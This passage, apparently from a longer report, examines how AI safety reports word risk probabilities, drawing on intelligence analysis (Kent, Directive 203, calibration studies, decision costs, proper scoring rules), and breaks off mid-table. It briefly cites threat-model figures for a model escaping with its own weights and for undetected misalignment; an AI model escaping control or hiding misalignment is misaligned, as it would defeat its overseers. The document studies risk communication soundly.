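Intelligence analysts, like AI safety evaluators, assess dangers they cannot observe directly, for readers who must act on the result. American analysts now have written rules for stating likelihood. The case for such rules goes back to a 1951 intelligence estimate that used the vague phrase "a serious possibility" to describe the risk of an attack on Yugoslavia.

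*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes how Sherman Kent learned that the phrase had misled people. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, the CIA body that had approved the wording. A few days after the estimate came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the Board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues the same question, and their answers produced the 20% to 80% spread mentioned earlier. This was their office's 29th estimate, and he wondered whether the Board had spent five months agreeing on sentences without agreeing on what they meant.

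Fear of blame may have played no part in this. People who disagree can all sign a vague sentence, and they may never find out that they disagree. A company's risk report is also written by a group. Anthropic's staff could not agree on how much of their faster progress came from AI, and a rating in words can hide that kind of disagreement.

### Kent's percentages

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, first listed 11 phrases and assigned odds to each. The distinctions were finer than the evidence could support, and readers would have missed them. The two men then started from the numbers instead and settled on five levels.

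| Kent's phrase | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 | 2–12% |

The chart has a gap between 12% and 20%, so an analyst who put the chance at 15% had no phrase for it. Kent also worried about analysts combining phrases. He counted "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", so a strict reader of "we believe it is likely" might multiply 75% by 75% and get 56%, when the writer only meant to sound modest.

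Kent reserved the word "possible" for important events whose likelihood analysts could not estimate. He wanted them to use it without "serious", "distinct" or any other modifier, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability fits this use quite well, since it concerned one grave danger and prompted a response. But Kent warned that readers stop being alerted by "possible" when it is used too often for minor matters, and the same is probably true of "cannot rule out".

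He thought that few estimates were truly impossible to make. Most were difficult, and he complained that for those analysts used an expression that sounded definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility". One of his examples was "serious possibility". Others were "apparently", "suggests" and "reportedly", which leave the reader unsure who is making the judgment.

Some colleagues liked the chart and pasted it on their office walls, while others laughed at it. Kent called his more serious opponents the poets and his own side the mathematicians. The poets thought that a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general impression, and one of them accused Kent of giving language a "bogus precision". Their best argument was that many readers will take away only a vague sense that something may happen, however carefully an analyst chooses "probable" over "almost certain". Kent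 said he deplored this but admitted it was true.

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's essay, partly supported each side. It found general agreement on what "probable" and some of its equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other terms. Rank was another obstacle, because the director of the CIA could rewrite a sentence by hand at the final meeting, and nobody junior to him would say that his phrase was not on the list. Kent gave up on getting an official vocabulary.

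### What Directive 203 requires

American intelligence agencies now have such a vocabulary. It is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in January 2015 to replace the first version, from 2007. ODNI oversees the agencies.

The directive's five general standards require analysts to be objective, stay independent of political considerations, deliver their work in time to be useful, draw on all available sources, and follow nine rules of "tradecraft", the profession's word for good working methods. One of those rules covers uncertainty and contains the scale below. Writers choose terms from one of the two columns, and if they mix the columns, they must note that the paired terms mean the same thing.

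| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The same rule requires analysts to state both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgment, but in separate sentences. "We have moderate confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks the rule. An analyst could instead write, "An attack is unlikely. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because it rests on one good source." This version is better mainly because it gives a reason. Likelihood and confidence are different, but they are hard to separate fully in practice because an analyst with poor evidence can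 seldom justify a probability near 0% or 100%. Hayden's low-confidence certainty about the Syrian site must have been hard to interpret for that reason.

Under another tradecraft rule, analysts should not "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". They should state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome as precisely as they can, partly so that others can later assess the judgment's accuracy. Likelihood, timing and nature are three of the four parts of a checkable claim, but the directive doesn't require the fourth, a resolution rule.

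Other rules in the directive would be useful in an evaluation report. Analysts should explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones on the same topic and what new information or reasoning changed it. They should discuss unlikely events with large consequences. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change their minds. These are close to falsification conditions, which none of the three AI reports in Reed and colleagues' study gave.

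ODNI has amended the directive at least twice since 2015. The first change, which the Pentagon's inspector general dates to December 2022, strengthened the position of the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure. The second requires agencies to train their analysts in the standards every year. As ODNI describes them, neither was about the likelihood scale.

### How analysts write in practice

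Before the directive, analysts had no settled way of stating likelihood. *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (Kesselman, 2008) examined 58 years of key judgments from National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most authoritative joint reports. It found that probability words were fairly rare and that analysts used a wide variety of them with little consistency. The blog Sources and Methods (2008) published Kesselman's chart of how often the key judgments predicted that something "will" happen, and noted that every expert the blogger knew agreed that certainty is impossible. Such predictions are easy to check, but they claim too much, which is the opposite of the fault Kent complained about.

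In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) examined 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 16 of them (4%) expressed any probability numerically, even counting betting odds and phrases such as "close to even". Seventy (18%) discussed several outcomes without indicating, even in words, how likely each was. More than half considered only one possibility.

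Only one of the 379 estimates gave numerical probabilities for more than two outcomes. *The Deepening Crisis in the USSR*, from 1990, set out four scenarios for the following year with a rough probability for each. Friedman and Zeckhauser think this format also makes it easier for agencies to agree. Authors who have to settle on one best judgment tend to broaden it until everybody can accept it. If they list several outcomes, they still have to argue about the odds, but nobody has to give up their preferred scenario.

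All these estimates predate the directive, so they show the problem it was meant to fix but not whether it worked. An estimate on Iran's nuclear programme from November 2007, five months after the directive's first version, is a discouraging early example of a report that defined its terms and then didn't follow the definitions. Its opening pages explained the difference between likelihood and confidence, but its key judgments used the word "confidence" 19 times to express how likely something was, and never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same judgment. One of them expressed "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a reader could not tell whether that left a 20% or a 60% chance that Iran was pursuing weapons.

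There is little public evidence on how analysts have written since 2015. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls the seven-point scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and reports that analysts seldom use it, because much of their best work happens in emails and phone calls. The same writer takes "quite unlikely" to mean less than 30% of the time, which doesn't match any band on the scale, and suggests that a customer could usefully learn that something was "likely, and more than probable", although "likely" and "probable" are synonyms on the directive's scale. This is one person's opinion, but it shows that someone who knows the scale can still use its words differently.

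Official checks concern procedure more than wording. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (DoD OIG, 2023) examined three military intelligence centres and US Cyber Command. During the pandemic, new analysts at the three centres and military analysts at Cyber Command went without training in the directive's standards. The centres also held fewer of the review boards that grade finished reports. Cyber Command was not formally required to hold these boards, and held none between March 2020 and March 2023. The inspectors did not test whether analysts chose the right words for their probabilities, or whether the events they called unlikely were rare.

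The statute behind the standards, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Assignment of Responsibilities Relating to Analytic Integrity*, requires regular reviews of finished reports by people who had no part in producing them. In December 2025 Congress dropped the requirement for an annual briefing on those reviews and added a yearly survey of intelligence staff about objectivity. The survey may reveal political pressure, but it will not show whether the agencies mean the same thing by "very unlikely".

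### Good procedure and accurate forecasts

An agency could follow every rule in the directive and still find that a third of the events it called "very unlikely" happened. Rules on wording make a judgment clear enough to check, but someone still has to check it. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) criticizes American agencies for never having systematically recorded how often their estimates turned out to be right, even though they graded how analysts produced their reports and held inquiries into famous failures. The directive in effect relied on the assumption that good procedure leads to accurate judgments, which is reasonable, but the agencies had no data to show whether it was correct.

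Because nobody measures accuracy, analysts' careers depend on other things. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that analysts gain by writing many reports, telling superiors what they want to hear, and working on topics that reach the President's daily briefing, whether or not they know much about those topics. An analyst who questions a shared assumption slows everyone down and gets no lasting credit for being right. An excellent analyst who gets one famous case wrong has no record of good forecasts to offset the mistake. In terms of the payoff model for AI labs, keeping a record of accuracy raises the reward for being right and lowers the blame for a single miss, and both changes favour precise claims.

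In a 2022 law, Congress required agencies to report how following the directive counts towards analysts' pay and promotion. But any such reward would still be for following procedure, and political pressure can outweigh it. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that American analysts are learning from a campaign of firings and withdrawn security clearances that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent.

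Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts log each report's main estimates in a database when they submit it, with a probability for each estimate. Someone would later record what happened. The published report could still use words instead of numbers. An analyst who wrote "likely" could accept a standard value, such as 65%, or privately enter a different one. If analysts refused to use numbers at all, the agency could still check whether the events they called "likely" happened more often than those they called "unlikely".

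Sceptics object that every intelligence question is unique, so past results are a poor guide to the next case. The reply is that the log would measure analysts' calibration across many different subjects, which is possible even though nobody can rerun an event like the Syrian civil war. Another common objection is cost. Abbot Smith, an intelligence official, estimated in 1969 that scoring nearly twenty years of national estimates would mean scanning at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that four people could keep up if each checked one judgment a day. Allowing for weekends and holidays, it would take about five people, which is still cheap for an intelligence service.

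A badly chosen accuracy score can reward analysts for pretending to be certain. Intelligence officials like to compare their record to a baseball player's batting average, the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose an analyst in 2012 thought Syria's president had a 60% chance of surviving the year. If she predicts that he will survive, her expected batting average is 0.6. If she instead gets credit equal to the probability she gave the actual outcome, her expected score for an honest answer of 60% and 40% is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but claiming 100% would raise it to 0.6. The Brier score, where lower is better, does not reward false certainty, but it makes analysts who work on easy subjects look more skilled. The best possible forecaster averages 0.25 on coin tosses but about 0.07 on whether the top card of a deck is an ace. An agency should therefore compare only analysts who work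 on similarly predictable questions.

### The Canadian forecasts

The best-known evidence on the accuracy of such forecasts comes from Canada. In 2014, David Mandel, a psychologist, and Alan Barnes, a former intelligence official, published *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*. They took forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, converted each stated likelihood into one of nine numbers, and compared these with what happened. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, they could do this for 1,943 of 2,897 forecasts, or 67%. The main results cover 1,514 forecasts.

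The forecasts were well calibrated, and the analysts gave clearly higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. Their main error was underconfidence, meaning that their probabilities were too close to 50%. To illustrate with invented figures, an underconfident analyst might give a 75% probability to events that happen 85% of the time and a 25% probability to events that happen 15% of the time. Underconfidence was worse on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. Mandel and Barnes could correct much of it afterwards by moving the probabilities away from 50%.

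The results fit the idea that incentives discourage commitment, because an analyst who fears blame would hedge most where a mistake matters most. They also fit honest caution, because a careful person hedges more on an important forecast. Either way, the analysts knew more than they were willing to state, and nobody could have discovered this from the wording of their reports alone. The method can't measure the analysts' accuracy on the third of forecasts that were unusable, which may have been the vaguest, and it is little help in judging forecasts of catastrophes that almost never happen.

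A rougher version of this test doesn't require the company to keep its own log. In a study that Friedman and Zeckhauser describe, Paul Lehner and colleagues asked several readers what probability they took each verbal forecast to express, averaged the answers, and compared the averages with the outcomes. Outsiders could do the same with an AI company's published predictions, without its help, provided that the company had said what would happen and by when. They couldn't test a claim that the risk of an undefined catastrophe is "very low", however many readers estimated the probability, because the company hasn't said what would count as the catastrophe.

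### Would the rules suit AI companies?

The likelihood scale would not suit AI safety reports, at least in its present form. Its lowest band runs from 1% to 5%, and it has no band for probabilities between zero and 1%. That may be good enough for an analyst asked whether a government will fall. For a catastrophe, a 1% chance every year adds up to about 10% over a decade and a 5% chance to about 40%, so a single label would cover two very different situations. The illustrative range given earlier for a model escaping with its own weights, 0.01% to 0.5%, lies entirely below the scale. Three more bands, each also spanning a factor of five, would extend it to 0.008%, though it is doubtful whether anyone has enough evidence to choose between them. Kent dropped his 11 phrases for a similar reason.

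Borrowing the scale unchanged could also mislead people. Anthropic calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", which the directive would define as 5% to 20%. In the earlier worked example, that definition would shrink the range for unprevented misalignment from a factor of 125 to a factor of 10, but the new range of 1% to 10% may be far above what Anthropic believes. An AI company needs its own definitions, fitted to the small probabilities it has to describe.

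The rules about reasoning are easier to apply to AI safety reports. The directive would forbid a rating such as Anthropic's "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It would also have required Anthropic to explain what new information or reasoning led to its higher misalignment rating in August, and to acknowledge its reversal on LAB-Bench.

The bigger difference is that an AI company assesses a product it wants to sell, whereas intelligence analysts mostly assess foreign governments and armed groups. A company usually gains when its model seems safe. Intelligence agencies often have the opposite incentive. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that analysts responsible for warning of attacks have a reason to exaggerate, since a higher probability gets a policymaker's attention. The Canadian analysts tended to give probabilities too close to 50%, which for a rare event means overstating the danger,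 for instance by giving 5% where 1% would be right. Commercial pressure could easily produce the opposite error, so the Canadian results are a poor guide to AI reports.

Readers of intelligence reports also have more power over the writers than readers of AI system cards do. Kent recalled that when analysts said something was impossible to estimate, officials asked what they were paid for, or threatened to take the question elsewhere. A journalist or customer reading a system card cannot insist on an answer like this. ODNI can set one vocabulary for every American intelligence agency, and the law requires a reviewer who did not help write the report. AI companies choose their own terms and, for the most part, their own reviewers. Even with legal authority behind the intelligence rules, some commands let training and reviews lapse for years, so voluntary rules at a company racing to release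 its next model would probably be weaker still.

Companies also find it harder to state probabilities because their reports are public. Most intelligence estimates are secret when analysts write them, so an estimated 10% chance of disaster alarms only a few officials. A private log of probabilities would give companies some of the same protection. The sealed staff probabilities suggested earlier could serve as this log if the outside body holding them also recorded what happened and scored the probabilities.

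## What does vague wording cost the people who decide?

A company can spend $10 million on a safeguard that would prevent a $10 billion loss. The figures are invented, and the safeguard always works. If p is the probability of the loss, the safeguard pays for itself when

p × $10 billion > $10 million

that is, when p is above 0.1%. An evaluation report rates the risk as "very low". A reader who takes this to mean 1 in 10,000 will turn the safeguard down, while one who takes it to mean 1 in 100 will buy it. The phrase allows both readings.

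| True probability | Expected loss without the safeguard | Better choice | Cost of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 million | Don't buy | $9 million |
| 0.1% | $10 million | Either | Nothing |
| 1% | $100 million | Buy | $90 million |
| 2.5% | $250 million | Buy | $240 million |

A company that buys needlessly wastes at most the $10 million price, but one that wrongly declines can lose far more. A careful reader who cannot tell what "very low" means should therefore usually buy. If 0.01% and 1% are equally likely, buying costs $4.5 million more on average than knowing the true figure would, because half the time it wastes $9 million. If the reader always assumes the lower figure and doesn't buy, the average extra cost is $45 million.

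Caution works less well when many risks have the same label. Suppose a report rates 20 risks as "very low". Each would cause a $10 billion loss and needs its own $10 million safeguard, but two have a 1% probability and the other 18 have a 0.01% probability. Buying all 20 safeguards costs $200 million and prevents an expected $218 million of losses, a gain of $18 million. Buying safeguards for only the two 1% risks would gain $180 million. A reader who buys all 20 because the label doesn't distinguish between them is $162 million worse off.

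Vague wording does no harm when every plausible reading leads to the same choice. For example, a safeguard that costs $100,000 could be worth buying whether the risk is 0.01% or 1%. But report writers rarely know what choices their readers face, so they cannot tell whether a vague phrase is precise enough.

### How differently people read the same words

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the general who wrote the report expected readers to take "fair" as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean favourable odds. He approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed. The general later blamed his wording,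 though nobody can know whether Kennedy would have refused if he had been told 30%.

Researchers have since asked thousands of people what such words mean to them. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pooled several of these studies. On average, people took "very unlikely" to mean 11.6% and "highly improbable" to mean 5.2%, although the two are synonyms in Directive 203. They put "unlikely" at about 20%, "quite unlikely" at 24.5% and "somewhat unlikely" at 31%, so adding "quite" or "somewhat" made the event sound more probable.

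All of these averages are far above the 0.1% at which the safeguard breaks even. A reader who takes "very unlikely" as 11.6% expects to lose $1.16 billion and buys the safeguard. If the writer meant 0.01%, that reader has overestimated the risk more than a thousandfold and wasted $9 million. Readers may treat "very low" differently from "very unlikely", but medicine has a similar problem with small risks. European guidance on medicine leaflets uses "rare" for side effects that affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies, found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average.

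How people read a probability phrase also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes research in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones, and for severe outcomes than for mild ones. An AI catastrophe would be both rare and severe, so the first effect would lower the probability readers infer and the second would raise it, and different readers may well infer different probabilities from the same phrase.

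*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) showed, in a study of 924 members of the public, that official definitions help only if readers see them. Participants read eight statements from American intelligence reports and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writer meant. One group saw only the words, while the other three could also see Directive 203's ranges, presented differently to each group. The researchers measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

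| How the range appeared | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| When the reader pointed at the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of those offered the table opened it. A company that defines "very low" in an appendix should expect similar behavior from its readers. The measure is somewhat strict, since a reader whose range is narrower than the official one scores lower, but the best estimates show the same pattern. Readers also disagreed more about negative words than positive ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "very unlikely" and 13 for "very likely", which is a problem for reports that mostly describe small risks.

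Readers of climate reports did even worse in Ho, Budescu and colleagues' *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. Only 25% to 27% of their best estimates fell inside the UN climate panel's official ranges for its probability phrases, although they had the table of those ranges. One reason is that the panel defines "very unlikely" as below 10%, which is more extreme than ordinary usage. The researchers built an alternative scale by finding the probability at which readers switch from one phrase to the next, and the share of matching estimates rose to between 40% and 50%. This method would not help much with AI risks, because it follows ordinary usage in giving "very unlikely" a range of 0% to 15%, so the phrase still could not distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 1% risk.

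Even a reader who learns one scale can be misled by another. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 60–90% in NATO's scale and 66–100% in the climate panel's, while Directive 203 has 55–80%. The order of word and number matters too. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from European food safety officials, cites an experiment in which people gave more weight to whichever came first. Those who read "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to think of outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range, while those who read "20% chance (unlikely)" erred about equally in both directions.

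Most people get a risk report's conclusions from someone else. Salmen (2021) had participants pass probability statements along a chain and found that those expressed in words were the most likely to change. Their distortion grew with each retelling, while distortion in the five other formats stayed constant. An AI model that summarises a report adds another retelling. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of probability. The models ranked the expressions as people do, but most gave "unlikely" a higher probability than people do. They put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with about 37% for people, who were split between taking it to mean close to zero and taking it to mean about even.

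Readers do worst when the writer wants to persuade them. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) told 500 people the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and had them describe it to someone who did not know. Only 14% of the writers preferred words to a number when both sides gained from an accurate guess, but the share was 25 percentage points higher when writers gained from a guess that was too high or too low. Most of them would not misstate a number, but they were more willing to describe the chance in misleading words.

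In a second experiment, academics described the results of a study to government policymakers. Policymakers whose academic had a reason to exaggerate estimated the effect to be 22% larger. In the first experiment, even readers who knew the writer's motives corrected too little for them. Policymakers might read a company's account of its own product just as trustingly, though nobody in the experiment was selling anything. Requiring ranges might not help. When Thaler and colleagues let writers choose between an exact number and a ten-point range, the motive to persuade made them 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range.

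### What forecasts lose in rounding

Even a reader who knows exactly which range of probabilities a word covers gets less information than the forecaster had. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters gave percentage probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

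The researchers grouped these percentages into bands that match common ways of expressing confidence, then replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its band. With three equal bands (low, medium and high confidence), everything from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. With two bands, which represent writers who say only "we believe" or "we judge", everything above 50% became 75%. For each question, they compared the average Brier score before and after rounding. An increase from 0.160 to 0.200, for example, is a loss of 25%.

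| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Loss with Directive 203's seven bands | Loss with seven equal bands | Loss with three bands | Loss with two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

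Directive 203's bands reduced accuracy almost not at all for most forecasters, which supports the view that seven well-defined phrases are enough, at least for questions like these. The coarser systems reduced accuracy much more, and the best forecasters lost the most under all of them.

Superforecasters lose so much because they often give probabilities close to 0% or 100% and are usually right. Suppose one gives 1% to an event that does not happen, for a score of 0.0001. Rounding to Directive 203's lowest band changes the 1% to about 3%, which scores 0.0009. With seven equal bands it becomes about 7% (0.0049), and with two it becomes 25% (0.0625). The last score is 625 times the first, though still much better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Percentage losses this large overstate the damage. The 562% is an average of the losses on separate questions, so questions that the superforecasters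 found easy must pull it up. Their median loss with two bands was 142%.

The results for the lowest probabilities matter most for AI, and they are mixed. When Friedman and colleagues rounded everything below about 14% to the middle of that band, the superforecasters' median score became 32% worse. The median score for forecasters as a whole improved by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Many ordinary forecasters were apparently too sure that unlikely events would not happen, and rounding reduced the penalty for this. The value of an AI company's precise figure for a small risk therefore depends on whether its staff forecast like superforecasters or like everyone else, which nobody seems to have measured.

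Forecasters gained more from precision if they had an hour of training in probability, worked in a team or answered more questions. AI evaluators could do all three, which is some reason for optimism. The forecasters who gained most were not simply the best educated or the best at mathematics.

Geopolitics may still be a poor guide to AI. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and every question had a clear outcome. Catastrophic AI risks stretch over years and may never produce an outcome that can be scored. Forecasters who can tell 5% from 10% within a few months may not be able to tell 0.01% from 0.1%, and the safeguard decision depends on that distinction. The study could also understate how much information is lost by using words instead of numbers. Its estimate depends on readers knowing the bands, but readers in the experiment by Wintle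 and colleagues often guessed them wrongly.

### Do numbers mislead?

The usual objection to numerical probabilities is that they convey, in the words of a leading intelligence textbook, "a degree of precision that does not exist". If so, a president who hears "65%" might act more rashly than one who hears "likely". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, using hypotheses registered in advance. Their participants were 407 national security professionals, most of them senior US military officers, and about 3,000 members of the public recruited online.

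In the first experiment, participants read a proposal for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to foreign security forces. Half got the probabilities in words and half got percentages. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information.

In two of the three groups, participants were more cautious when they saw percentages instead of words. Online participants who saw percentages supported the actions less, by 0.45 points on average. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage scenario, average support for acting was 4.52 with percentages and 5.33 with words, while support for waiting was 4.11 with percentages and 3.14 with words. Among the other 208 officials, who read all three scenarios, the overall difference in support was 0.10 points, which could easily be chance.

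It is less clear why numbers made people cautious. The hostage scenario gave a 65% chance that the hostages were in the building and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they were. People could multiply these to see that the mission had only a 52% chance of success, which they couldn't do with "likely" and "very likely". The numbers may also have described a riskier mission than the words did. The researchers translated "unlikely", the word for the chance of killing civilians, as 35%, although most people take it to mean about 20%. Some of the caution may have come from the size of the numbers rather than their use. In Salmen's experiment, numbers made people more willing to act on a message, so the effect probably depends on the action and the figures.

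The second experiment did find that using percentages harmed the accuracy of the people making the estimates. Participants judged the probability of 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven verbal phrases. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers converted every answer in both to the average number for the matching phrase. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than officials who used words, and the gap among online participants was 11%.

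Excess certainty explained the gap. Officials who used percentages gave estimates that averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words. Most of the gap came from the weakest forecasters. Without the worst quarter, the officials' gap shrank to 5%, and in the better half there was no significant difference. Other ways of converting words into numbers also gave smaller gaps, of 6% to 11% for the officials. The researchers suspect that trained analysts would be less affected.

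For an AI company, this is a more serious objection than false precision. Staff who are new to probabilities might write 0.01% when the evidence supports a figure no lower than 1%, and a reader who relied on their report would decline the safeguard and lose an expected $90 million. A vague "very low" would at least have left the reader free to be careful. The finding is consistent with the study of 888,328 forecasts, because the participants in that study had chosen to forecast in numbers and had practised. It suggests that companies should train their staff and check their estimates before anyone relies on them.

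### Five estimates and no answer

In the spring of 2011, President Obama's advisers estimated the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The CIA officer leading the search said 95%, the agency's deputy director of intelligence said 60%, most others said around 80%, and a few went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

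Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that Obama's advisers should have combined the estimates for him. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, the combined estimate is their average, 69%. It should arguably have been higher, because the lowest estimate came from a team ordered to argue against the evidence. Leaving that one out raises the average to 78%. Obama's 50% gave the low estimates more weight than they deserved, perhaps because people tend towards even odds when a question seems complicated.

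Averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start by giving a country a 5% chance of attacking its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but each has found a separate reason for alarm, so the combined estimate should be higher than either. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, multiplying the odds shows how much higher:

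combined odds = (30/70 × 40/60) ÷ (5/95) ≈ 5.4

That is a probability of about 84%. An adviser who averaged the two would have turned a probable attack into an improbable one.

Obama also needed to know how much the estimate might change if he waited. The two authors recommend giving a decision-maker a single probability and saying how far new information could move it. The range matters only when the decision-maker can wait. For a choice that has to be made today, they argue, "between 40% and 80%" is no different from 60% unless some part of the range is more plausible than the rest.

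Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. The confusion did no visible harm, but it could have if the probability Obama required to order the raid had been between 50% and 69%.

When probabilities are very small, the decision can depend on how they are combined. Say three evaluators put the risk in the safeguard example at 0.01%, 0.02% and 1%. The company should buy the safeguard if it uses the average, 0.34%, but not if it uses the median, 0.02%. If the three are equally credible and have seen the same evidence, Friedman and Zeckhauser's reasoning favours the average, but the highest estimate then almost entirely determines the result. A regulator who receives three such reports needs to know why the most worried evaluator is worried.

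### Has vague wording changed decisions about AI?

The best-known disputes over AI risk reports include misreadings and delays. None includes a documented case of a company, regulator or customer making a worse decision because a rating was vague, so most of the harm has to be inferred.

Delay is the best-documented effect of vague wording. For almost three months, until METR published its November review, legislators and other companies deciding how soon to prepare did not know how close Anthropic privately thought it was to doubling the pace of its research. The claim that any of them would have acted differently had they known is an inference.

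At least one reader, a blogger, wrote incorrectly that Anthropic's rating for automated research had not changed. A security team that relied on the post would have missed an increase in risk. Even a team that noticed the increase would not have known what to do about it, since neither word used in the ratings implies a budget.

Companies' own rules have also been worded unclearly. Until Anthropic clarified its threshold for doubled progress, the threshold was ambiguous enough that the company could have acted much too early or too late, though there is no sign that it did either. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic was right to release Claude Sonnet 4 without its stricter protections, but nobody has shown that the decision led to harm.

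Vague findings have sometimes prompted a strong response, as when doubts about biological weapons led Anthropic and OpenAI to add safeguards. But when the finding is vague, nobody can check whether the response was proportionate. A filter that blocks legitimate biologists may be justified if the risk of catastrophe is 1% but not if it is 0.0001%, and "cannot rule out" could describe either risk.

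Investors who assessed Anthropic from its filing of 26 October 2026 similarly had little reason to expect the company to declare 15 days later that it had met its acceleration threshold. A stated probability of meeting the threshold by the end of the year would have been more informative, but it is unknown whether it would have changed how they valued the shares.

Documented cases may be scarce because these decisions are hard to observe. Companies and agencies seldom publish how they read a rating, and a reader who has misunderstood "very low" usually has no way to find out. Researchers could get around this with an experiment. They could show officials, insurers and corporate customers real sentences from evaluation reports, present the $10 million safeguard decision, and ask what probability each sentence conveyed and whether they would buy the safeguard. If nearly all made the same choice,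 the wording would matter little for that decision. If they split, researchers could use the table of wrong choices to estimate roughly what the disagreement costs.

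## Can scoring make honest, precise forecasts pay?

A lab that publishes a precise risk estimate and turns out to be right gets little credit, because hardly anyone checks. Scoring forecasts and paying or ranking people by their scores could change that. The choice of formula matters because some formulas, such as a batting average, reward analysts for faking certainty. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe.

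### Why honesty gives the best score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports r. If the event happens, her Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is (1 − r)². If it doesn't, her score is r². Her expected score is therefore

E(r) = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and she can't change it. The term (r − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. Since lower scores are better, she should report exactly what she believes.

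The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. The expected score is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which is also lowest at r = p. The table gives both expected scores for someone who believes the probability is 20%.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
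|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | Infinite |
| 1% | 0.196 | 0.929 |
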